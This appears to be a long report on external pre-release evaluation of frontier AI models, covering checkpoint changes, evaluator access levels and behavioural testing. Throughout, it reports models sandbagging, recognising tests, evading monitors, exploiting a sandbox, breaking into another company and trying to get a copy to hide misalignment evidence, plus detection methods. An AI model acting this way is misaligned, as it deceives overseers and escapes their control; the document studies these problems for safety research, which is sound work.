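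Suppose a checkpoint scores 42, with a 95% confidence interval of 37 to 47, on a test where the danger threshold is 50. The evaluator reports that the model is below the threshold. The developer then trains the model further, which raises its score by 6 points before release. If the uncertainty stays the same, the interval for the released model is 43 to 53. The best estimate, 48, is still below the threshold, but the interval now includes scores above it. If the true score is normally distributed around the estimate, the chance that it exceeds 50 has risen from less than 0.1% to about 22%.

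The original finding would still have held if the gain had been less than 3 points, because the top of the first interval was 47. The evaluator could state that limit in its report, and the developer could then try to show that the gain was below it. But the developer's measurement of the gain also has error. If the gain is 6 plus or minus 4 and the two errors are independent, the combined margin of error is √(5² + 4²), or about 6.4, and the interval widens to roughly 42 to 54.

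Rerunning the same test on the release version might not settle the matter. A score of 48 plus or minus 5 would leave the evaluator just as unsure, because the interval extends above 50. Bringing the whole interval below 50 would require a margin of less than 2 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so the evaluator would need more than six times as much, which would be hard to collect in the last days before a launch.

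Refusals could cause the same problem without any extra training. Suppose the checkpoint got 42 of the test's 100 questions right and refused 10. Its success rate on the 90 questions it answered would be about 47%, and its overall score would have been 52% if it had also answered the 10 refused questions correctly. OpenAI calculates this upper limit for its test of biological weapons know-how by counting every refusal as a success.

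In practice, the argument probably holds for most capability results. Anthropic generally repeated all its evaluations on every snapshot of Opus 4, and OpenAI's final sweep on GPT-4.5 served a similar purpose. Information from the developer can also help an evaluator interpret its results. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR says it was more confident that the GPT-5 results were not misleading because of OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist".

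Results about behaviour are much harder to carry over to the released version. Anthropic says the final Opus 4 behaved very differently from the snapshot Apollo tested, after changes that included restoring one dataset. Successive models can differ just as much. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs in one Anthropic simulation, and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. Testing only the older model could not have shown the size of this improvement. Evaluators need to rerun their tests of behaviour and filters on the release.

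### Updates after launch

Even if the version tested matches the one released at launch, the released model may change later. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports comparison scores for the latest versions of its older models, and warns that these may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch. A product's name can therefore cover several versions. A dated name, like the one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at least lets an evaluator state which version it used.

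After launch, evaluators can test the product as ordinary customers, without an invitation from the developer. They may lose special access, such as a version with fewer refusals, but they have more time and can test the filters used in the released product. The two government institutes planned more extensive testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after its release, partly because they expected users to discover better techniques than the institutes had found in a limited period. An early result would be easier to use if the evaluator gave its date and the version tested, and if the developer announced which later changes were large enough to call for a new test.

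### Models in use before release

Even if the tested and released versions are identical, testing before release does not address the risks during the months when only the company has the model. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Testing before release makes sense for products like cars and toys because the main danger is to the customer.

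METR describes several ways a model could cause harm before its release. Someone could steal its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run the model. Employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue goals nobody intended, even during training, such as by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A company can end internal use or withdraw a product, but the risk of theft remains as long as it keeps the weights. METR therefore wants developers to forecast capabilities and test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, and to improve their security, internal monitoring and public disclosure. It still thinks testing before release is probably necessary.

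Companies do use unfinished models. OpenAI's staff worked with a pre-final version of GPT-5.5, and OpenAI used records of that work, and of work with GPT-5.4, in a safety test. It gave GPT-5.5 the start of each record and had it produce the next step, with a simulator replacing outside tools. OpenAI estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4, though nearly all of the misbehaviour was minor. Misbehaviour at the second-highest level of severity appeared in 0.01% of cases for both models, and none reached the highest level. The results are reassuring about internal use, but OpenAI designed and ran the test and supplied the data.

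In July 2026, OpenAI's models autonomously broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during safety testing. The breach made it harder to call the danger from internal agents speculative, as an objector could still have done in 2025. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites it as proof that some of the riskiest behaviour can appear before release. In a much less serious case, which Anthropic rated as low severity, an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off test environment, and read files outside it. Both cases support METR's call for attention to earlier stages, but they also show that early testing is risky unless the testers can contain the model.

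By September 2026 OpenAI had put GPT-6 Astra through what it called a "blocking alignment evaluation process" before internal use. "Blocking" presumably means that staff could not use the model until it passed. This is close to what METR had asked for, although an internal check does not let outsiders test the same version.

METR's proposal also creates a timing problem for external evaluators. If they test a model before internal use, it may change a great deal before launch. Waiting for the final checkpoint would give them results that describe the product well, but by then employees would have been using earlier versions for weeks or months. Covering both risks would require testing at both points, and the reported access windows suggest that even one proper test is hard to fit in.

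METR has responded by looking beyond individual releases. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes analysing a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its own research. These analyses cover a company over a period of time, so their results depend less on which checkpoint becomes the product.

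METR had the final checkpoint when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It took some comfort from the fact that OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR wrote that it might become more worried if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. It thought a traditional pre-release test could not check for this, since checking would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

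## What evaluators could see and do with the model

Two evaluators can test the same checkpoint for the same ten days and learn very different things about it because their access differs. One may only be able to send prompts and read the answers, while the other can also read the model's reasoning, remove its refusals or train it further. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) uses terms from software security for these levels of access. Black-box access covers a system's inputs and outputs, white-box access covers its inner workings, and grey-box access is anything in between. A language model's inner workings are its weights and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

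### From ordinary queries to white-box access

An evaluator can use ordinary queries to find out whether a model will do something dangerous for a customer. One success shows that it will, but a failure may only mean that the model refused or that a filter blocked the request or response.

Developers limit how many queries an account can send. With a higher limit, an evaluator can measure how often the model succeeds and whether it would do better with more tokens. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, it allowed the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, more than in any of its earlier evaluations. The model's performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so METR could be fairly sure it had not cut the model off too early. At 32 million tokens each, the 385 attempts that METR checked for cheating could have used up to 12.3 billion tokens.

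Full reasoning traces help an evaluator work out why a model produced a result, such as whether it withheld a correct answer or detected that it was being tested. METR examined 81 traces from Codex-Max. METR staff read 30 from scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let someone die, and a monitor built on GPT-5 scanned the other 51 for signs of sandbagging. The monitor flagged seven, all false alarms. It had previously caught 79% of artificial examples.

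METR rightly drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample. If the model had sandbagged in 2% of these runs, METR would still have had roughly a one-in-four chance of finding no examples. Traces are also much less informative if training has taught the model to keep its intentions out of them. OpenAI told METR it had applied no direct pressure of that kind, and METR assumed this was true without checking.

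A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals, so evaluators can use it to test what someone could do after getting past those refusals. Anthropic tested how well a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. It did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

Filters can still block a helpful-only model's answers, and an ordinary model still refuses some requests when the filters are off. An evaluator who can switch each layer on and off can measure how much each contributes. Suppose a helpful-only model with no filters answers all 100 requests in a harmful set. With filters on, it answers 10, and the ordinary model without filters answers 4. If the layers failed independently, the finished product, which has both, would answer fewer than one of the 100 (10% × 4% = 0.4%). If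 it answers 3, the same requests tend to defeat both layers. Someone testing only the finished product would see the 3 answers but not know that a jailbreak that removed the refusals could raise the number to 10.

Grey-box access includes the probabilities a model uses to choose each token at random, which the ordinary product may hide. Developers usually provide them as logarithms. Suppose a model would choose sabotage in a multiple-choice scenario 2% of the time. An evaluator can read that figure directly from the probabilities, but would need almost 800 attempts to estimate it from the answers alone with a standard error of half a percentage point. Reading the probabilities saves fewer attempts when a model reasons at length first, because its final probabilities depend on the reasoning it happened to produce.

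Fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own examples, helps evaluators find out whether it has a dormant dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers almost entirely undid a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on a small number of harmful examples. A refusal is therefore poor evidence about what a thief could do with the weights, or what a customer could do if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

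With white-box access, an evaluator can look for failures that nobody thought to prompt for. Gradients show how a small change in the input would change the output, so a search program can repeatedly adjust a prompt to make a forbidden answer more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to try. Evaluators can also alter the model's activations directly. If the model stays safe even then, they have better grounds for thinking that no prompt will make it behave unsafely.

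Activations can also provide evidence that a model lacks some tendency. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. The evaluator could test whether a classifier can tell from the activations alone if a user has claimed to be liberal or conservative. If the classifier can't, the model probably isn't using that information, though the classifier might be too weak to detect it. The researchers acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

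### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that querying a model and reading its outputs isn't enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts too many possible inputs for evaluators to try them all, so they have to guess which ones matter. Guessing is an unreliable way to find jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave). Without further assumptions, no finite number of harmless answers can guarantee that the next one will be harmless.

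They also have practical complaints. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself doesn't help much, since its explanations often don't match how it reached the answer. A developer who learns only that a certain prompt caused a failure can do little except train on that example, which may not fix the cause.

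"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" recommends giving auditors white-box access and "outside-the-box" access, meaning documents, code, data and the developer's own test results. It also recommends that auditors disclose what access they had, because readers can't interpret the results without knowing this.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the necessary minimum. It argues that black-box results reflect how the system would behave in practice, that the method works on any model, and that it carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers disagree less than they appear to, since neither treats ordinary queries as useless and this one leaves open when auditors need more than black-box access.

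A better objection to Casper and colleagues is that white-box tools could not provide strong guarantees in 2024 either. They concede that nobody knew how to thoroughly analyze a model's computations at scale. Evaluators can also get some of the benefits of white-box access without having it. For several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2, researchers built the attack on an open model and then tried it on the closed one.

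Even so, the argument is strong where it matters most for pre-release testing. Developers often cite outside tests as evidence that a model lacks some dangerous ability, which is what black-box testing is worst at showing. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from wider access, but readers can judge the argument without assuming they are neutral.

### Three proposed access levels

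*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, including Casper, 2026) proposes three access levels (AL) intended to give developers and evaluators a common vocabulary. It matches these levels to the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice.

| Level | Access to the model | When it might suit a release |
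|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning traces, filters on or off | A minor update, or a new model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, log-probabilities and the filters' responses | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, fine-tuning towards a custom objective and direct access to the filters | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the evaluation |

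Evaluators would also get more background information at each level. AL1 and AL2 require at least 20 business days, and AL3 requires more.

The two papers define "black-box" access differently. Casper and colleagues (2024) use the term for querying a model and seeing its outputs. Charnock and colleagues also include access to raw reasoning, helpful-only models and models with filters disabled, presumably because the evaluator still sees only text. They class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, whereas Casper and colleagues treat it as a white-box method. An evaluation that counts as black-box in 2026 may therefore involve much more access than those the 2024 paper criticised.

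The 2024 paper works out what a rigorous audit needs, whereas Charnock and colleagues match access to the risk of the release. They would accept AL1 for a minor update, even though they think it supports no more than basic assurance. This is a sensible way to allocate limited effort, but it requires someone to judge how risky the model is before the evaluation meant to measure that risk. In a voluntary system, the developer usually makes that judgment.

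The time requirement is demanding too, since none of the windows whose length is stated in the earlier table would meet even AL1. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless believe AL2 is clearly within developers' reach. They based their levels on public information and acknowledge that companies may be giving evaluators more access than has been reported publicly.

### What evaluators received

Before o1's release in December 2024, the British and American institutes tested its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that housed the American institute, describes "a limited period of pre-deployment access". That phrase could mean anything from a few days to several weeks, and it doesn't indicate whether the testers saw the model's hidden reasoning. Access to that reasoning could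 greatly affect how testers interpreted a failure by a reasoning model like o1.

*OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025) gives the company's account of its closer work with the same two institutes on safeguards that year. CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two previously unknown security flaws. CAISI's demonstration attack got past the protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. From May, the UK institute attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, on a weekly schedule and with access to non-public tools.

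Charnock and colleagues list some of the help that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the two institutes for testing safeguards, including details of how the companies had built the safeguards, documented vulnerabilities and the scores that filters gave to individual messages. A score lets a tester see whether a blocked message came close to getting through and then improve on it, instead of learning only that it was blocked. Under the proposed scheme this was grey-box access, although it covered the filters and not necessarily the model behind them.

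METR reports that it received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November and a version with visible reasoning traces the next day. The second version lacked zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer keeps no copy of what the evaluator sends. Without it, evaluators risk revealing their private test tasks to the developer, which may be why METR examined traces from only some of its runs.

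A second checkpoint arrived on 7 November, and on 11 November OpenAI told METR to treat it as final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. METR collected most of the results in its report after this warning, and sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 14 November. An access statement that mentioned only two weeks of access and visible reasoning would have been accurate, but readers would not have known how much of the work METR had to do at the end.

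Access to reasoning traces seems to have become more common in 2026, at least for METR. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without human knowledge or permission, so it needed to test the models staff were using, not only the next model due for release.

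METR had much of the model access in AL1 during its June evaluation if the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol was helpful-only. OpenAI did not list fine-tuning or access to activations among the things it provided.

METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Access to a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests would probably have added little, since a model has no obvious reason to refuse such work. Evaluators testing whether a model can help make a weapon need that access far more, so a fair comparison of access has to consider what each evaluator was trying to find out.

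White-box access is still the largest gap. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not piloted it on closed models, although it had proved the most useful kind of access for finding harmful behaviour and possible sandbagging in open models.

### Why developers limit access, and what could be done about it

Developers can give evaluators most of the access described here through an API, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Evaluators can read traces, test a helpful-only model or switch off filters this way. They can even fine-tune the model, as OpenAI's customers could with GPT-3.5. Theft of the weights is probably the most serious worry, since a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards, but it is not much of a reason to withhold these kinds of access.

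Casper and colleagues propose what they call de facto white-box access, in which evaluators can run any analysis they like but can't copy the weights. Even so, the results may reveal too much about the model. Researchers have used log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture, and certain combinations of weights and activations could let someone reconstruct parts of the model. Designing an interface that is both flexible and secure was still an open research problem when their paper came out.

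Developer-run queries avoid some of this. The evaluator writes a test using a mock version of the model, and the developer runs it on the real one. OpenAI did something similar when it ran METR's classifier over o3's hidden reasoning. The evaluator has to trust that the developer ran the test as written and returned all the results, but can partly check this by including cases whose correct results it already knows.

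Evaluators could also work at the developer's secure facilities. Casper and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. AI companies have begun to allow something similar. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days on site at OpenAI to investigate the July 2026 breach, and 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed. METR was investigating a past incident, not testing a model before release, but its visit makes it harder to argue that on-site work is impractical.

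Trade secrets are a more serious problem for evaluators who work with several rival companies, because they could accidentally reveal one company's secrets to another. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, since developers regularly recruit researchers from one another. To prevent leaks, METR (2026) gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see its outputs. It also warns staff that confirming they *don't* have access to something can reveal information.

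A developer can also show an evaluator its secrets but restrict what the evaluator publishes. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This frustrates readers, but METR learned much more than it would have if Anthropic had refused access altogether.

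Developers also worry about misuse. An evaluator could use a helpful-only model for an attack, but it is more likely that someone would steal the evaluator's access. METR (2026) describes two security incidents. In one, in March 2026, an attacker stole a key to public models from a researcher's badly secured application and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice, partly because its evaluations normally use so many tokens, partly because it was not paying for them, and partly because it had the generous usage limits that evaluators need.

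In May, attackers probed METR's systems, possibly looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer exposed unpublished data, including some outputs from sensitive models that METR had put in the database by mistake. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had exploited it.

These near misses support the developers' objection, but they also suggest which precautions help. The stolen key worked only for public models because METR had not given that researcher any sensitive access. The database was a closer call because the separation between sensitive and ordinary data had failed. METR has since hired a security lead, added spending alerts where it could, and isolated its public applications from its internal systems. Developers could reduce the risk further by issuing keys that expire when testing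 ends and by keeping the most dangerous versions on site.

The engineering work is harder to deal with. The developer's staff have to set up special versions of the model, secure them and answer questions, often while they are busy preparing a launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison, which would save time on negotiation and coordination, but the tools for AL3 would still have to be built. Privacy-preserving software that could give evaluators deeper access without exposing the model is still too inefficient for reliable use at large scale.

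Even fine-tuning requires more than access to the model. Casper and colleagues note that finding the right settings can take weeks or months of testing, so evaluators would work much faster with the developer's own code. Evaluators also need time to use any extra access. If a developer builds special tools for them but gives them only a week to finish, the tools may add very little.

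## What tests of behaviour can miss

Even with plenty of time, the right checkpoint and good access, an evaluator learns about a model mainly by watching what it does in tests. The model may be able to do more than it shows there, and it may act differently once people start using it. Evaluators particularly worry about weak elicitation, sandbagging and evaluation awareness, which can each cause these differences and make a dangerous model look safe.

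### How the three problems differ

Even a developer with unlimited access to a model can fail to elicit its abilities. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic tested whether the model could take a harmful action so rarely that testers would miss it. Anthropic concluded that it had elicited this ability too poorly for the results to be very useful, and it had no other test of the ability ready.

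Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by the model itself. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes GPT-5 sandbagging in 2025 to avoid having its capabilities removed, so that it could better achieve a long-term goal.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives an example from a test of whether the model would flatter a user's political opinions. Another AI model played the user and repeatedly stated a strong view, then switched to the opposite one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that this was the third time and wrote, "I think you're testing me".

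A model that is aware it is being tested may still behave as it would elsewhere, in which case the test result is valid, but the evaluator can't easily tell whether this is so. Weak elicitation and sandbagging mostly distort measurements of what a model can do, while awareness of testing can also make a model look better behaved than it is.

### An auditing game with known answers

Evaluators rarely find out whether they were right about a real model, so they struggle to measure how well their detection methods work. In an auditing game, they practise on models whose secrets somebody already knows. Marks and colleagues ran a blinded auditing game in 2025, which inspired the one in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) by Taylor, Black and colleagues. Most of the second team worked at the UK AI Security Institute. Unlike the earlier game, theirs included honest models meant to attract false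 accusations.

A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test. A "blue team" of about the same size played the external evaluators. It received the models and their scores on tests of reasoning, programming, science, hacking and tic-tac-toe, and had to work out which models were sandbagging and on which tests. It could compare each model with a small one that it knew was not sandbagging.

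To win, the blue team had to be at least 90% confident that each sandbagger was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that any honest model was. It also needed evidence that a referee could follow. It had 160 person-hours for phase one and 80 for phase two, and could train the models only in phase two. The table gives its confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
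|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team judged one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two, slightly worse than random guessing would have done on average. The team probably overstated its confidence because the rules rewarded extreme answers, but the direction of its errors is still informative.

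In phase one, the blue team relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts to see whether scores jumped. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weaker model's genuine mistakes, and the team concluded that Cedar was the only one of the five models fit to deploy.

The honest models looked suspicious because they were odd. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. An AI agent that read Baobab's transcripts suggested the model's score of 49.9% on hard science questions might be deliberate because it was so close to 50%. Yew was a copy of the small honest model, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team thought it was a bigger model, expected more from it and concluded that it was underperforming on purpose. An evaluator who overestimates a new model could easily make the same mistake.

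### Which detection methods worked

| Method | Access needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Outputs | Missed Cedar, gave moderate grounds for suspecting Oak, and raised many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Queries and control of the system prompt | Some honest models gained as much as the sandbaggers |
| Deception probes | Activations | Pointed to Cedar, failed on Oak, and raised false alarms |
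| Training on one correct answer from the same test | Fine-tuning | Restored both sandbaggers' full performance, but some honest models improved too |
| Training on a different test | Fine-tuning | Helped with Cedar but not with Oak |
| Training the model not to refuse | Fine-tuning | No gains |
| Adding noise to the weights (after the game) | Weights | Small, inconsistent gains |
| Sparse autoencoders (after the game) | Activations | Some suspicious signs, but the researchers disagreed about their value |

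A probe is a simple classifier of a model's activations. The blue team trained its probes on activations recorded while a model followed instructions to play an honest or a dishonest character. It then checked whether activations during the real tests looked more like the dishonest ones. Cedar's did across many tests, and no other model's scores were as consistently high.

The blue team had this evidence in phase one but didn't trust it enough to use it. Baobab's double negatives set off its probe too, and nobody found a clean way to correct for that. Maple's scores looked high only because the blue team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations. With a larger and more varied set, the effect disappeared. Oak's probe failed a basic check, so the blue team sensibly ignored it. (Sparse autoencoders, which the researchers tried later, break activations down into components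 that people can try to interpret.)

Fine-tuning worked best. For each test, the blue team trained the suspect model on one correct solution written by a stronger model, then ran the test again. Cedar improved sharply, and the blue team caught it.

The blue team missed Oak because it ran out of time to set up this training for tasks that use tools, including the hacking challenges. It trained Oak on other tests instead, saw no improvement in hacking and wrongly became less suspicious. After the game, the researchers found that training Oak on a single hacking example raised its score by 35 percentage points, a jump that would probably have exposed it. They also think more training runs would have cleared Yew.

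Baobab would have remained a problem because it gained 10 points on the science questions after training on one example, although it had been honest all along. The small model that everyone knew to be honest also gained 10 points on some reasoning questions this way. Oak had been hiding only about 13 points of hacking ability. So a jump after training shows that the earlier score was too low, but the cause could be sandbagging or weak elicitation.

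The cause of a low score hardly matters to an evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model is, because training corrects the score either way. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training for now to remove any sandbagging, rather than wait until it can be reliably detected. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model is deceptive needs to know the cause.

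The game may make the problem look easier or harder than it is. The red team trained the models directly to sandbag, so the models didn't have to reason about it and left no incriminating reasoning to read. Models that sandbag without such training might reveal it in their reasoning, but they might also be harder to train out of it, for instance if they perform well whenever they detect signs of training and underperform elsewhere. The method also needs correct answers to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research. Ten models, including those in a practice game, and one blue team are too few to calculate reliable error rates.

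### Claude Sonnet 4.5

In September 2025, Anthropic gave the UK institute and Apollo Research snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortly before its release. Both organisations sent preliminary findings on what Anthropic called fairly short notice.

The institute found that the model mentioned being in an evaluation, unprompted, 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1, both earlier models. In Apollo's tests, Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being tested 58% of the time, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1. The two evaluators used different scenarios, so their percentages can't be compared with each other, but both saw a large increase.

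However, when the institute directly asked Sonnet 4.5 to distinguish tests from real use, the model did about as well as its predecessors. It may therefore have become more inclined to mention tests without becoming better at recognising them.

Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception in 0% of cases, compared with up to 12% for other models. But in at least some tests, the model was more likely to behave honestly when its reasoning showed that it suspected it was being tested, and Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low rate. Apollo also found evidence of sandbagging when the model had clues that a high score would lead to "unlearning", the removal of the tested ability.

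Suppose a model deceives people in 10% of situations it believes are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test 58% of the time, the evaluator will see deception in 4.2% of runs. If a later version suspects a test 95% of the time, the figure will fall to 0.5%, although the model is just as deceptive in real use as before.

Anthropic called the model's comments an urgent sign that it needed more realistic scenarios, but did not think they undermined its overall conclusion. The model had behaved much the same in pilot use as in testing. Many subtler scenarios had never prompted such comments, and the ones that did would have looked strange to a person too. This is a reasonable defence for everyday behaviour. Pilot use is weaker evidence of how a model would act in the rare, high-stakes situations that Apollo's scenarios are meant to imitate.

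It was also possible that awareness had no effect on the model's honesty, and that the most obviously artificial scenarios were also the least tempting. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports a test for a direct effect, in which Apollo and OpenAI edited the reasoning of an earlier model, o3. Its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages about being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

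So thinking about a test made o3 behave better, but even with the inserted passages, the model acted covertly almost a fifth of the time. An evaluator can't run this experiment with ordinary queries, because it requires editing the model's reasoning partway through.

### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Four months later, an evaluation was stopped because of the model's awareness that it was being tested. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It released the model on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo first got access.

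In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often remarked that it was being evaluated. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop. A summary that Apollo co-wrote, printed in Anthropic's system card, says that the testing should not be treated as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic added that it still wanted to work with Apollo and others on the problem.

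Apollo Research was still testing other models before release when it "declined" to assess Opus 4.6. Its *Scheming research* lists that decision and its findings on OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex under the same date, 5 February.

Apollo's existing tests might have been enough if the model had shown less awareness of being tested, and with more time Apollo could have tried to build better ones. Apollo did not say when its findings were due or whether it had asked for an extension, so it isn't clear how much Anthropic's schedule limited its testing.

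A rough example shows why Apollo might reasonably have given its clean preliminary result so little weight. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is willing to sabotage its developer. If a willing model can't recognise the test and is caught 90% of the time, a clean result lowers that probability to about 0.5%. If it usually recognises the test and is caught only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability only to about 4%.

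If Apollo had published its preliminary finding with a caveat, many readers would probably have taken it as a pass, so declining was more useful to them. But the public got no outside view from the evaluator that specialises in testing for scheming, and Anthropic released the model anyway.

The UK institute had three working days with an early snapshot of Opus 4.6. It tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working inside an AI company, and reported no instances. Souly, Kirk and colleagues describe this approach in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). The model acts as a research assistant in a simulated lab, and the researchers also measure whether it can distinguish the simulation from real use.

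On that last point, the institute's results for Opus 4.6 need careful reading:

| Measure | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single test as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less than its two predecessors, but was the best of the three at recognising them when asked. An evaluator who only counted mentions would have concluded that the models were getting worse at recognising tests.

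Surprisingly, Apollo saw high levels of spoken awareness, while the institute saw it in only 2.3% of interactions. This is most likely because Apollo's scenarios looked more like tests, though the checkpoints may also have differed. Either way, a rate of spoken awareness describes a model in a particular set of scenarios and shouldn't be quoted as a fixed trait.

The institute found no research sabotage in its tests, but it acknowledged that a model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or wait until it was confident that nobody would catch it. It also acknowledged that it had tested only a limited number of scenarios.

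### Later models in 2026

Evaluation awareness remained a problem after Opus 4.6. In May, Apollo Research reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed. The AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that neither spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But when asked, every model it tested could reliably tell its scenarios from real use. The models could therefore have worked out that they were being tested, though this doesn't show that they were thinking about it during the tests.

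According to Forkast, Apollo found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, mentioned being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. Transformer points out that the model may have become worse at noticing tests, or may have noticed them and said less. METR's findings make the second explanation harder to dismiss. METR saw the model reason a good deal about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

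Apollo did give an assessment this time, and found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models. Comparing models avoids some of the difficulty, because a flaw in the scenarios affects every model. It works less well if one model is better than another at recognising the scenarios as tests, or at not revealing that it has.

By September, OpenAI itself reported that reasoning traces had become less informative. It found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could sandbag without being detected. These were adversarial tests, and OpenAI's other results suggested that Astra was better aligned than its predecessor. A few days after publishing the system card, OpenAI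 added to its caveats that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Anthropic had seen a similar change in Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, it told the model to carry out a harmful side task without looking suspicious to a monitor. Opus 4.6 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 26% of the time, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 completed the side task undetected in 18% of attempts, which Anthropic considered low but significantly higher than for earlier models in the same setting.

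### What more time would fix

Extra time helps most with weak elicitation, because evaluators can keep improving their set-up without looking inside the model.

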